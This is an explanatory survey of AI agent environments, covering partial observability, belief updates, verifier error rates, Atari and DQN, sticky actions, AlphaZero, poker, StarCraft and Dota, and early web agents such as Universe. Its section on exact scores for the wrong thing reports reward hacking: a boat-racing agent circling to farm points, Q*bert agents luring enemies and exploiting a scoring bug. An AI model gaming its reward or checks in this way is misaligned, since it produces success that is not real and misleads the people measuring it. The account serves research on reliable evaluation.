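# Agent environments, from games to the web, code and computer use: what agents can observe and how their results are verified

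## What an environment is, what an agent sees of it, and what a verifier does

An agent environment is the system in which an AI agent acts, such as a video game, a website, a code repository or a desktop computer. The agent, today usually a large language model, chooses the actions. The environment includes the rules for what each action changes and what the agent sees afterwards. Researchers use environments to train agents and to measure how good they are. In the 2010s the best-known environments were games, including Atari games and Go. From about 2023 much of the work shifted to ordinary software, including working copies of websites such as those in WebArena, and by 2026 agents were also acting on live systems that people depend on.

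Every agent environment raises two questions: how much the agent can observe, and how reliably anyone can tell whether it did the job. These are separate questions because success is often not hard to judge even when the environment hides a lot from the agent. Ordering something from a website shows why, and the example also introduces most of the terms.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a blue kettle from an online shop. The *state* of the environment is everything at that moment that affects what can happen next, including how many kettles are in the warehouse, what is in the cart, whether the login is still valid, what the payment company's server is doing, and which orders are in the shop's database. The agent receives only an *observation*, which here is a web page, either as a screenshot or as text. The page shows a small part of the state and is sometimes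 wrong, since an "in stock" label may be ten minutes old. The agent responds with an *action*, such as clicking or typing, and the resulting change from one state to another is a *transition*. Transitions can involve chance, so the same click on "Place order" usually works but occasionally times out.

One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, and the full record of what the agent observed and did during it is a *trajectory*. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns to say how well the agent did. A video game already has a score, but for a shop someone has to write a rule, such as 1 if the right kettle is on order at the end and 0 if not. A *reset* then empties the cart, deletes the order and restores the stock, so that the next attempt starts from the same state.

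*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on more than 2,000 publications, separates the environment from the task. It defines the environment as the states, actions and transitions. The task adds the reward, the starting state, the point at which the episode ends and the weight given to later rewards. One shop can therefore host many tasks, such as ordering a kettle, returning it or finding the cheapest one with a steel lid. Someone has to write a rule for judging success in each task, so even a faithful copy of a shop can come with a bad rule.

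### The same thing as a formal model

The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R). An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, even if the effects of its actions are uncertain. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption and adds two elements to the tuple, making it (S, A, T, R, Ω, O).

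| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of possible states | every combination of stock, cart, login, payment and order records |
| A | the set of possible actions | clicks, typing, scrolling |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ | how often a click on "Place order" really produces an order |
| R(s, a) | the expected immediate reward for action a in state s | 1 for finishing with the right kettle on order, otherwise 0 |
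| Ω | the set of possible observations | every page that the browser could display |
| O(s′, a, o) | the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′ | how often a failed order leaves a blank page |

The "Markov" in the name refers to an assumption about T and R: the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. This sum usually includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

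In an MDP, the policy can be a simple lookup from state to action. This does not work under partial observability, where an observation does not settle what the state is. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building. If it reacts only to its current sensor readings, it will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Adding some randomness to its choices helps a little by keeping it from looping forever, but to act well it has to remember what it did and what it observed. The same problem arises in the shop, where a page with an empty cart appears both before the agent has done anything and after a successful order. An agent that responded to the page alone would add another kettle to the cart after the order.

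So the policy has to take the history as its input. For agents built on language models, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the history as the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far, and the policy as giving each possible next action a probability based on that sequence. In practice, the history is mostly text that the model reads before it answers. How much of it the model gets depends on the *harness*, the software that links the model to an environment and determines its tools, memory and form of observation. A harness that drops old steps to save space can remove the only line that distinguishes two pages that look identical.

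The formalism doesn't fit perfectly. Luo and colleagues point out that many modern environments, particularly those with language, memory or tools, violate the Markov assumption. In theory, one can usually fix this by adding more to the state, such as the payment company's queue, the time of day, or what another customer is about to buy, but nobody could write down the full state for a real shop. For websites and desktops, the tuple helps keep the parts distinct, but nobody computes with it.

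### A blank page after the click

Now the agent clicks "Place order" and the page goes blank. Suppose the order was equally likely to fail or go through, and that a blank page follows 90% of failed orders and 20% of successful ones. How likely should the agent think it is that the order failed?

Kaelbling and colleagues call the agent's probabilities over the possible states its *belief state*, b, and derive the rule for updating it from basic probability theory. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

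b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

with the sum running over all the old states s. The part in square brackets is a prediction of how likely s′ is after the action, before looking at the result. O then weights the prediction by how well the observation fits s′. The division just makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For the kettle, the prediction is 0.5 for failure and 0.5 for success. Failure gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and success gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The total is 0.55, so the probability of failure is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%.

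That belief is fairly strong, but it would still be unwise to act on it directly. If the agent assumes the most likely state is the true one and clicks again, the user ends up with two kettles in about 18% of such cases. An agent has to take its own uncertainty into account, and sometimes the best action is one that mainly provides information. For example, the robot can read a sign on the wall, and the shopper can open the page that lists past orders. In a POMDP, these are ordinary actions. Opening the list uses a step and produces an observation, and an optimal policy weighs the extra step against the value of the observation.

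An agent can also become more certain of its state while its observations stay the same. In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands somewhere in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move goes in the intended direction 90% of the time and the opposite direction 10% of the time, and an agent that would run into a wall stays put. At first, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three plain squares. It then moves east twice and does not see the goal either time. The probability that it is in the easternmost square rises from 33% to 45% after the first move and 74% after the second, which an agent using only its latest view could not have worked out.

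### How much harder hidden state makes planning

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows how partial observation affects the computation needed to find an optimal policy, given a complete description of the process. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when the state is fully observed, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the description. With partially observed states, it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The paper also shows that, in this case, there is most likely no efficient way to follow an optimal policy step by step, even with unlimited computation in advance.

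Planning under partial observation is difficult because the right second action depends on what the agent observes after the first, so the plan has to branch. With two possible observations after each action, a 20-step plan is a tree with 1,048,575 points at which it must specify an action. An agent that observes nothing has an easier planning problem (NP-complete, in the paper's terms) than one with some observations, because its plan is a single list of actions.

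PSPACE-completeness does not by itself prove that planning with hidden state takes more than polynomial time. The proof also requires that PSPACE contain problems with no polynomial-time solution, which nobody has proved. Proving that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP would establish this, but it is not known to be enough for the further result about computing in advance. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, though perhaps not quick to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. P versus NP was still open as of that post in December 2026.

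The theorem has limited practical relevance because it concerns the best possible policy in the worst case. A shopping agent only needs a policy that is good enough on the sort of website people actually build, and it starts without a complete description of the site. The complexity also depends on exactly what the planner is asked to find. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy among those with a small description is complete for a different class, NP^PP, which lies within PSPACE.

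Fully observed environments can still be hard to solve. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, and 30 independent yes-or-no facts about a shop already give more than a billion states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that a very compact description of a system can make the optimal policy impossible to find efficiently, just as hidden state can. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, dating from 1995) had argued that fully observed processes are efficiently solvable in theory, but that large ones still lacked fast practical algorithms. Go players can see the whole board, yet no program beat the best of them until the 2010s. The theorem is a reason to expect trouble from hidden state in general, but it can't rank two actual environments by difficulty.

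### Verifiers and their mistakes

Only the agent faces this uncertainty. The grader can resolve it immediately by checking the shop's database for an order with the right customer and kettle, which turns the agent's 82% into either 0% or 100%.

A *verifier*, or grader, decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a rule of a game, a script, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. It may have access to parts of the state that the agent never sees, so partial observability and unreliable grading are separate problems. Grading can be unreliable even when everything is visible. Every line of a mathematics research paper is on the page, yet in its collection of open problems, *FrontierMath*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes evaluating such papers as laborious and error-prone even for humans. Epoch AI responded by looking for unsolved problems where a fairly simple program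 can check a proposed solution, which improves the check without changing what is visible.

What a verifier should check depends on the goal. In *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents*, Hartmann and Koller (2024) distinguish between goals that require reaching a certain state of the world (a kettle has been ordered) and goals that require answering a question (what does the cheapest kettle cost?). Of the 24 tasks they tabulate, seven compare the final state with a goal state, at least in part, and six compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. These are *outcome checks*, which examine only the final state or product. Four tasks compare the agent's actions with a reference trajectory. This is a *process check*, which examines the steps the agent took to reach its result. The rest rely on the environment's own reward, a model or human judges.

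Both kinds of check can go wrong. An outcome check on the kettle will pass an agent that ordered three, cancelled two and read the customer's old messages. A process check that requires a reference trajectory will fail an agent that found the kettle through the search box if the reference used the menu. Environments also differ in how an episode ends. Hartmann and Koller note that most require the agent to declare that it has finished, while some stop automatically once the goal state holds, which makes the task easier. The kettle task would be much easier if the shop ended the episode when the order appeared in the database, because the agent would not have to work out what the blank page meant.

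An outcome check also gives little help in finding what went wrong. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses OSWorld, a test in which agents operate real desktop programs. OSWorld usually returns only success or failure at the end, so it is often unclear from a failed trajectory which earlier click caused the failure.

A verifier checks what its author wrote, which may differ from what its author meant. If the script looks for "an order containing a kettle", a red kettle passes even if the task called for another colour. Even the strictest checkers have this weakness, including Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) says the main worry about Lean is that someone may have coded the theorem incorrectly, in which case Lean confirms a different theorem from the one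 people care about.

Two kinds of wrong verdict follow. A *false pass* is a verdict of success on an attempt that did not do the task, and a *false fail* is a verdict of failure on an attempt that did. If the false-fail rate is the share of good attempts that the verifier rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad attempts that it accepts, then

measured score = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

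If an agent actually completes 70% of its tasks, and the verifier has a false-fail rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 5%, the measured score is 64.5%. Successful attempts that pass contribute 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and failed attempts that pass contribute 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015.

The error here is five and a half points, but its size depends on the agent's true success rate. With this verifier, a perfect agent scores 90%, and a leaderboard would not show why it never scores higher. An agent that completes 10% of tasks scores 13.5%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only for an agent with a true rate of one third. The verifier also shrinks the differences between agents: two agents with true rates of 70% and 80% score 64.5% and 73%.

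Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate: (0.645 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) = 0.70. The error rates are usually unknown, because people must check a sample of attempts by hand to measure them. They may also differ between agents. An agent that often leaves a task half done, but with everything the script checks in place, will get more false passes than one that fails by giving up, so a correction calculated for one would be wrong for the other.

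### Closed and open environments

The question about the kettle could be answered from the database because somebody had access to it. Such access depends a good deal on how closed the environment is. In the most closed environments, such as a board game on one computer, the experimenter can reset everything, nothing else interferes, and the rules stay fixed. The most open environments change by themselves, other people use them at the same time, and the agent's actions have lasting effects. In the live shop, for example, the price may change overnight, another customer may buy the last blue kettle, and the credit card charge is real.

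Most environments lie somewhere between, and can be closed in one respect and open in another. A copy of the shop on a private server resets cleanly and has no other customers, though it may still have random delays. Standard OSWorld assumes that only the agent is active on the desktop, which Zhou and colleagues note is rarely true in deployment. They added interruptions, one for each of 300 tasks, such as pop-ups, dialogs and windows that steal the focus. The model they started from solved 22.7% of the tasks without interruptions and 20.3% with them, counting a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The drop is small, but the interruptions were mild by design. The agent could always recover from them, and they never affected the files that the verifier reads. This desktop is therefore less isolated than the original but just as easy to reset and grade.

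Li and colleagues give two reasons for staying near the closed end. Real-world environments are impossible to reproduce exactly, and mistakes in them have serious consequences, for example when using an untested driving system on real roads. But simulated environments take a lot of work to build and cover only the situations their designers thought of.

Openness also affects the verifier. If the last blue kettle sells out halfway through an attempt on the live shop, a script that looks for an order will record a failure, though it is hard to fault the agent. Running the attempt again won't show whether the agent made a mistake, because the shop has changed. A researcher who tests an agent on someone else's website also normally has no access to the orders database, so the only evidence is the pages the site displays, which are much the same as what the agent saw, and perhaps whether the kettle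 is delivered.

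## Games that keep their own score, 2013–2019

Games sit at the closed end of that range, and each game provides its own score or result. This made them the standard place to train and compare agents for most of the 2010s. But games differed greatly in how much the player could observe, and their scores, though always correct, did not always measure what researchers cared about.

### How an Atari cartridge became an environment

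*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; published in a journal in 2013) described software, known as ALE, that lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. ALE is built on an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware so that the original game code runs on a modern computer. The console drew 60 frames a second and the emulator could run at up to 6,000, so an agent could play up to 100 minutes of a game in one minute.

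The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory. The game's code sits on the cartridge and never changes, so everything that changes during play, such as the ball's position, the lives left and the score, has to fit into those bytes. The hardware also has registers and timers, but for practical purposes the memory is the state. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the memory and the joystick input are enough to work out what happens next.

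By default, the observation is one screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The 18 actions are nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in the score from one frame to the next. For each game, ALE has a short routine that reads the score from memory rather than from the screen, and another that detects the end of the game.

Bellemare and colleagues also used their access to that memory to test how much it would help the agent. They trained the same simple learning method on five kinds of input, four computed from the screen and one consisting of all 1,024 bits of memory. The results were an early sign that showing an agent more of the state does not automatically make it play better. With the memory as input, the agent scored 44 in Boxing, against 16 for the best screen-based version, but it scored only 3,281 against 6,459 in H.E.R.O.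 and 304 against 3,365 in Zaxxon. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that the picture contains structure that is hard to extract from the bits. Their learner could only add up weights for single bits and pairs of bits, so a stronger one might have got more out of the memory.

Being able to save the emulator's state and return to it helped much more. A search program could try a series of moves, see what they scored, and go back to try others before choosing a move. In Asterix, such a search scored 290,700, while the best learning agent scored 987. The search took about 15 seconds of computing per move and still couldn't try every sequence, because 18 possible actions at each of 60 frames give about 10^75 sequences for one second of play.

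### One frame hides the direction of the ball

A single screen of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. A ball at column 80 is moving right if it was at column 76 a moment ago, and left if it was at column 84. These two cases call for different paddle movements but look the same on the current screen.

DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network) was the best-known attempt to learn such games from pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described the task as partially observed for this reason. In principle, they treated the entire history of screens and actions as the state, but they used only the last four frames because a neural network of that period could not easily take an input of unlimited length.

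The software converted each frame to grey, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked four frames into one input. For each action, the network estimated the total discounted reward that would follow if the agent took that action now and played well afterwards. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. The target for each estimate was the reward received after the move plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. Training nudged the network towards this target, using moves drawn at random from a store of the last million frames.

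The agent chose an action only on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so the stack covered about a fifth of a second. That is long enough to show which way a ball is moving. *Pixel to policy* (2023) reports that in its Breakout training, an agent without stacked frames was poor at sensing where the ball was heading.

Skipping frames could hide objects from the agent. The Atari could draw only a few objects at once, so many games drew some of them on even frames and the rest on odd ones. The slow glow of a 1970s television hid the flicker from people. In Space Invaders, the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible to an agent looking at every fourth frame, though a person playing on a television would have seen them. The harness was therefore hiding part of the game's state, and Mnih and colleagues switched to every third frame for that game.

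Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the larger version of the experiment in *Nature* in 2015 as *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a separate network on each of 49 games, with the same design and settings, for 50 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. To remove flicker, they took the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames. They reported results on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester, after about two hours of practice on the game, is 100%. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games and scored above 75% on 29. It did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to carry out a long plan before scoring any points.

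Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, thought that four frames made these games fully observable, and could not find an exception among the 49. (Blackjack on the Atari hides the dealer's cards, but ALE did not support it.) Machado and colleagues write only that stacking frames reduces partial observability. Their wording seems safer, because Montezuma's Revenge has many rooms and the last fifth of a second of play does not show which doors the player has already opened in other rooms.

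Hausknecht and Stone then made the observations less reliable. In their "flickering" Pong, each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. They compared a DQN that received ten stacked frames with a recurrent network, which receives one frame at a time and carries forward an internal memory. Both learned to play. On nine ordinary games, the two kinds of network did about equally well on average, but results varied widely by game. The recurrent network scored 2,875 in Frostbite against the other's 519, but 3,269 in Beam Rider against 6,923. When agents trained on normal screens were tested on flickering ones, both kinds lost much of their score, though the recurrent one lost less. The score remained exact because blanking the screen did not change the game's memory.

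### Memorised games and sticky actions

Neither the original console nor ALE had a source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always produced exactly the same game. An agent could therefore do well by memorising a good sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues built a program called the Brute, which kept a tree of every action sequence it had tried and the resulting rewards. In a deterministic game, a sequence of actions always earns the same rewards, so the Brute simply replayed the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison that used a different protocol, it had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

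They proposed *sticky actions* as a remedy. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A new action therefore takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and so on, for an average delay of a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. A person would hardly notice this delay, but it disrupts memorised sequences of actions. If a sequence changes action 100 times, the probability that every change happens on time is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

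The Brute, DQN and a simpler learning method were each run on five games, with and without sticky actions. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, which lasted 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
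| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders, but with them it scored far below DQN in every game tested. DQN's scores barely changed, as one would hope of an agent that reacts to the screen.

Other researchers had already tried simpler fixes. DQN's tests began with a random number of frames in which the agent did nothing, so that each game started slightly differently. Machado and colleagues object that this has no effect in Freeway, and that the game remains deterministic after the start, so a program like the Brute still does well. Replacing some actions with random ones breaks memorised sequences, but it can also make a competent player fail. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single wrong hop can cost a life. Under sticky actions,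 the agent can let go of the joystick before it reaches the edge, and the emulator will probably register this in time.

Sticky actions make the environment slightly less observable, because what happens next depends on which action the emulator last carried out, and the agent is not told. This seems worthwhile, since the resulting scores were much better evidence of skill. The practice spread. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turned sticky actions on by default, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, even when the game and the method have the same name.

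### Go and chess, where the rules decide

Observation and verification are easiest in board games, because both players see the whole board and the rules determine who has won. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Finding a good move among so many positions is hard, but a short program can recognise checkmate without error.

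DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. It had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that it beat the original 100–0 after three days of training. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well.

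*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned from the exact results of its games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the final result. The program uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations before each move. At the end of the game, the rules give +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the results, and its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. No human judge could have graded all 89 million games, and the network would also have learned from any mistakes a judge made.

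In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It won 60 games of Go and lost 40 against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

Even in these games, the pieces on the board are not quite the whole state. A chess player who has moved the king may no longer castle, and a position that occurs three times is a draw, but neither fact is visible from the pieces. AlphaZero's input for chess therefore included castling rights, a repetition count and the number of moves without progress, along with the last eight positions. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman, the current stones alone do not make Go fully observable either, because the rules forbid repeating a position. Luo and colleagues list chess and Go as fully observable games that need no history, which is correct if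 the state already includes the relevant history.

Human Go players normally agree on where the boundaries lie before they count, but a program playing itself may stop before that is clear. For training, DeepMind therefore used stricter counting rules that give a result for any final position. To save computing time, it also let AlphaGo Zero resign games that looked lost. The result of those games then depended on the program's estimate instead of the counting rules, and some of them could have been won. DeepMind measured how often this happened by playing 10% of the training games to the end without allowing resignation, and it set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistaken. It could measure this false-fail rate because the counting rules gave the true result of each game played to the end.

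Scoring every game correctly also does not establish which player is better. If two equally strong programs played 100 games of Go, one of them would win at least 60 about 6% of the time. The 60–40 result is decent evidence that AlphaZero was the stronger program, but weaker evidence than the shogi match. All three results apply only to the opponents and conditions tested, here one minute per move on specified hardware.

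### Hidden cards, certain winners

Several of the best-known game results of the period came from games that hide much of their state from the player. Hidden state therefore did not first arrive with later work on websites and desktops, as Atari and Go alone might suggest.

In two-player Texas hold'em poker, each player holds two private cards. Before any shared cards are dealt, a player who has seen only their own cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. If the opponent folds, the player may never learn which hand it was. Good play also requires keeping one's own cards hard to guess, which means sometimes betting with a bad hand. Despite this hidden information, the number of chips won or lost gives a clear score.

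Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

A match needs many hands because luck can hide a player's advantage. Suppose a player has a true advantage of 0.05 big blinds per hand, which is substantial among professionals, and the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. The uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is 10 divided by the square root of the number of hands. After 10,000 hands it is 0.1, twice the size of the advantage, so the better player could easily be behind. The advantage reaches two standard errors only after 160,000 hands.

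The organisers of the Libratus match removed some of the luck by dealing each set of cards twice. While one professional played a hand against Libratus, another played the same deal with the sides switched, so any good cards the program got in one room went to a human in the other.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), played six-player poker. In the main experiment, it faced five professionals at a time for 10,000 hands over 12 days. To reduce the effect of luck on the results, the researchers used a statistical method called AIVAT, which estimates how much each situation is worth. If the program is dealt two aces, AIVAT subtracts roughly their average value from its winnings, and if it is dealt a bad hand, AIVAT adds something back. These corrections average out to zero over all possible deals, so a poor estimate makes the method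 less effective but does not favour either side. Brown and Sandholm estimated that they needed about a tenth as many hands with AIVAT as without it. Pluribus won 0.048 big blinds per hand with a standard error of 0.025, which is slightly less than two standard errors above zero even after the correction.

Poker results are so noisy because the deal is random, not because cards are hidden. Backgammon hides nothing from either player, and its dice cause the same difficulty. Evaluating a player from game results therefore raises two questions: whether each result is correct, and how many games it takes to learn something about the player. In poker, checking the result of a game is trivial, but learning about the player takes many games.

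StarCraft II and Dota 2 hide state in another way. In StarCraft II, two players build armies on a large map, and each sees only what is near their own units. A "fog of war" covers the rest, so players have to send out scouts and remember what they found. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar agent had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. That version could take in every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. A newer version that had to use the camera lost a live game to one of the same professionals. The newer version had also had less training, so the loss doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, but it made clear that the task of playing StarCraft depends on what the interface provides.

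The final version, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019), kept the camera and limited how fast the agent could act. Playing anonymously on the game's public server, the agent ranked above 99.8% of active human players. During training only, the part of the system that estimated the chance of winning also received the opponent's observations. The designer of a simulator can use hidden state in this way to help an agent learn, then withhold it when the agent plays.

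Dota 2 is a contest between two teams of five, also under fog of war. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, defeated OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against members of the public. The agents received about 16,000 numbers, rather than screen images, describing what a human in their position could find out. They chose from 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. The win rate is exact for that restricted game but may not carry over to the full one.

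OpenAI trained these agents with rewards for winning and for things that usually help a team win, such as collecting gold and killing opponents. A game lasted about 45 minutes and involved about 20,000 decisions, so a single win or loss at the end gave very little indication of which decisions mattered. Only wins counted in the final matches, which therefore tested whether the extra rewards had worked. Many Atari-style games have no such separate test because points are their only measure of success.

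### Exact scores for the wrong thing

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, people try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent trained on this score in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way round the course. It never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

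This is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The score counter worked correctly and the agent did what it was trained to do, but the assumption that more points meant better racing was wrong. It is roughly true for human players because they already want to finish. If the task is to finish the race, a verifier that reads the score gives a false pass here, while one that reads the finishing position does not.

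Researchers had seen milder cases in Atari games from the start. In Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat every learning agent, because an agent that does not play never loses a point. They capped the length of games partly because an agent could otherwise go on forever without serving. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can maximise its score by collecting small rewards in a loop while ignoring what people would consider the goal of the game.

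The number that an agent learns from may also differ from the one on the screen. Games award points on very different scales, so DQN's training replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. DQN could then use the same settings for every game, but an agent trained this way cannot tell a 10-point target from a 1,000-point one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this is not the same as optimising the original score, which is the score the published tables reported.

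In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used the games' points unchanged and trained agents with an evolution strategy, a method dating from the 1970s. In each round, the computer makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, lets each play one game, and combines the 50 that scored highest into the next network. The method uses only the final score, so it is a fairly pure test of what the score rewards.

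In Q\*bert, the player is supposed to change the colour of every platform on the pyramid and then move on to the next level. One agent collected some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could repeat this indefinitely.

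Another agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms then began to blink instead of the second level starting, and the game awarded the agent close to a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. For comparison, the expert human in the 2013 DQN paper scored 18,900.

This agent averaged 263,242 over 30 games, about 14 times the human expert's score, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The average alone would be misleading, because the agent failed to trigger the bug and scored low in 22 of the games, and got nearly a million in the other eight. The games differed only in how long the agent had to wait at the start, up to 30 steps.

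Researchers used these scores as evidence that a method could learn to play games in general, and knowledge of one programming error from the 1980s is poor evidence of that. The agent did complete the task as written, which was to get the highest score, and it did so better than anyone had expected. Human record hunters look for such bugs too.

Sticky actions would probably have made the bug harder to exploit, since Machado and colleagues mention Q\*bert as a game where exploiting a bug takes a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Sticky actions would do less to stop the agent that lured enemies off the edge. It could watch the enemy and wait for the right moment, and the game would still award points if its actions were slightly delayed.

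## First attempts to move agents from games to web pages, 2016–2023

Websites lack the built-in score, clean reset and fixed rules of an Atari game. An airline's site has no score for a visitor's progress, a booked flight stays booked, and the page's layout may change. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers tried several ways to reward agents for web tasks.

### Universe reads the score off the screen

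OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform that let agents use ordinary programs through a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels of a 1024 by 768 screen and sent back mouse and keyboard events. Universe needed no access to a program's code, so the same agent could in principle play a game, browse the web or edit a spreadsheet.

Getting a reward was harder, because programs store their scores in too many different ways for OpenAI to have read them all from memory. Many games show a score, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits off the screen. Standard text-recognition software struggled with the odd fonts and moving backgrounds. This verifier had no better view of the game than the agent did, and any digit it misread became a wrong reward. It also didn't work for programs that display no score. Of the 1,000 Flash games (small browser games) in the first release, only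 100 had a reward function.

Universe also ran in real time, whereas the Atari emulator waits for the agent's next move. OpenAI warned users that an agent could not take "thinking breaks", and that a reset returned before the program was ready, so the first observations were empty. Over the public internet, a screen took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, and the agent's response took effect about 40 milliseconds later, by which time a game running at 60 frames a second had advanced nine frames. One agent still learned Pong in an hour at four times the normal speed. It scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same version scored −11.

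Agents did less well on the web tasks. On some of them, an agent learning by trial and error had great difficulty finding any reward, though training it to copy human demonstrations worked. OpenAI soon returned to games with Gym Retro, which replaced Universe. *Retro Contest* (2018) presented the platform, which started with 30 Sega Genesis games. The games ran on emulators, so a program could again read the score from memory.

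Andrej Karpathy worked on web agents within Universe. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called that work "way too early", because an agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward and so has almost nothing to learn from. He thought researchers needed large language models first and could then train agents on top of them.

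### World of Bits: recorded sites and tiny pages

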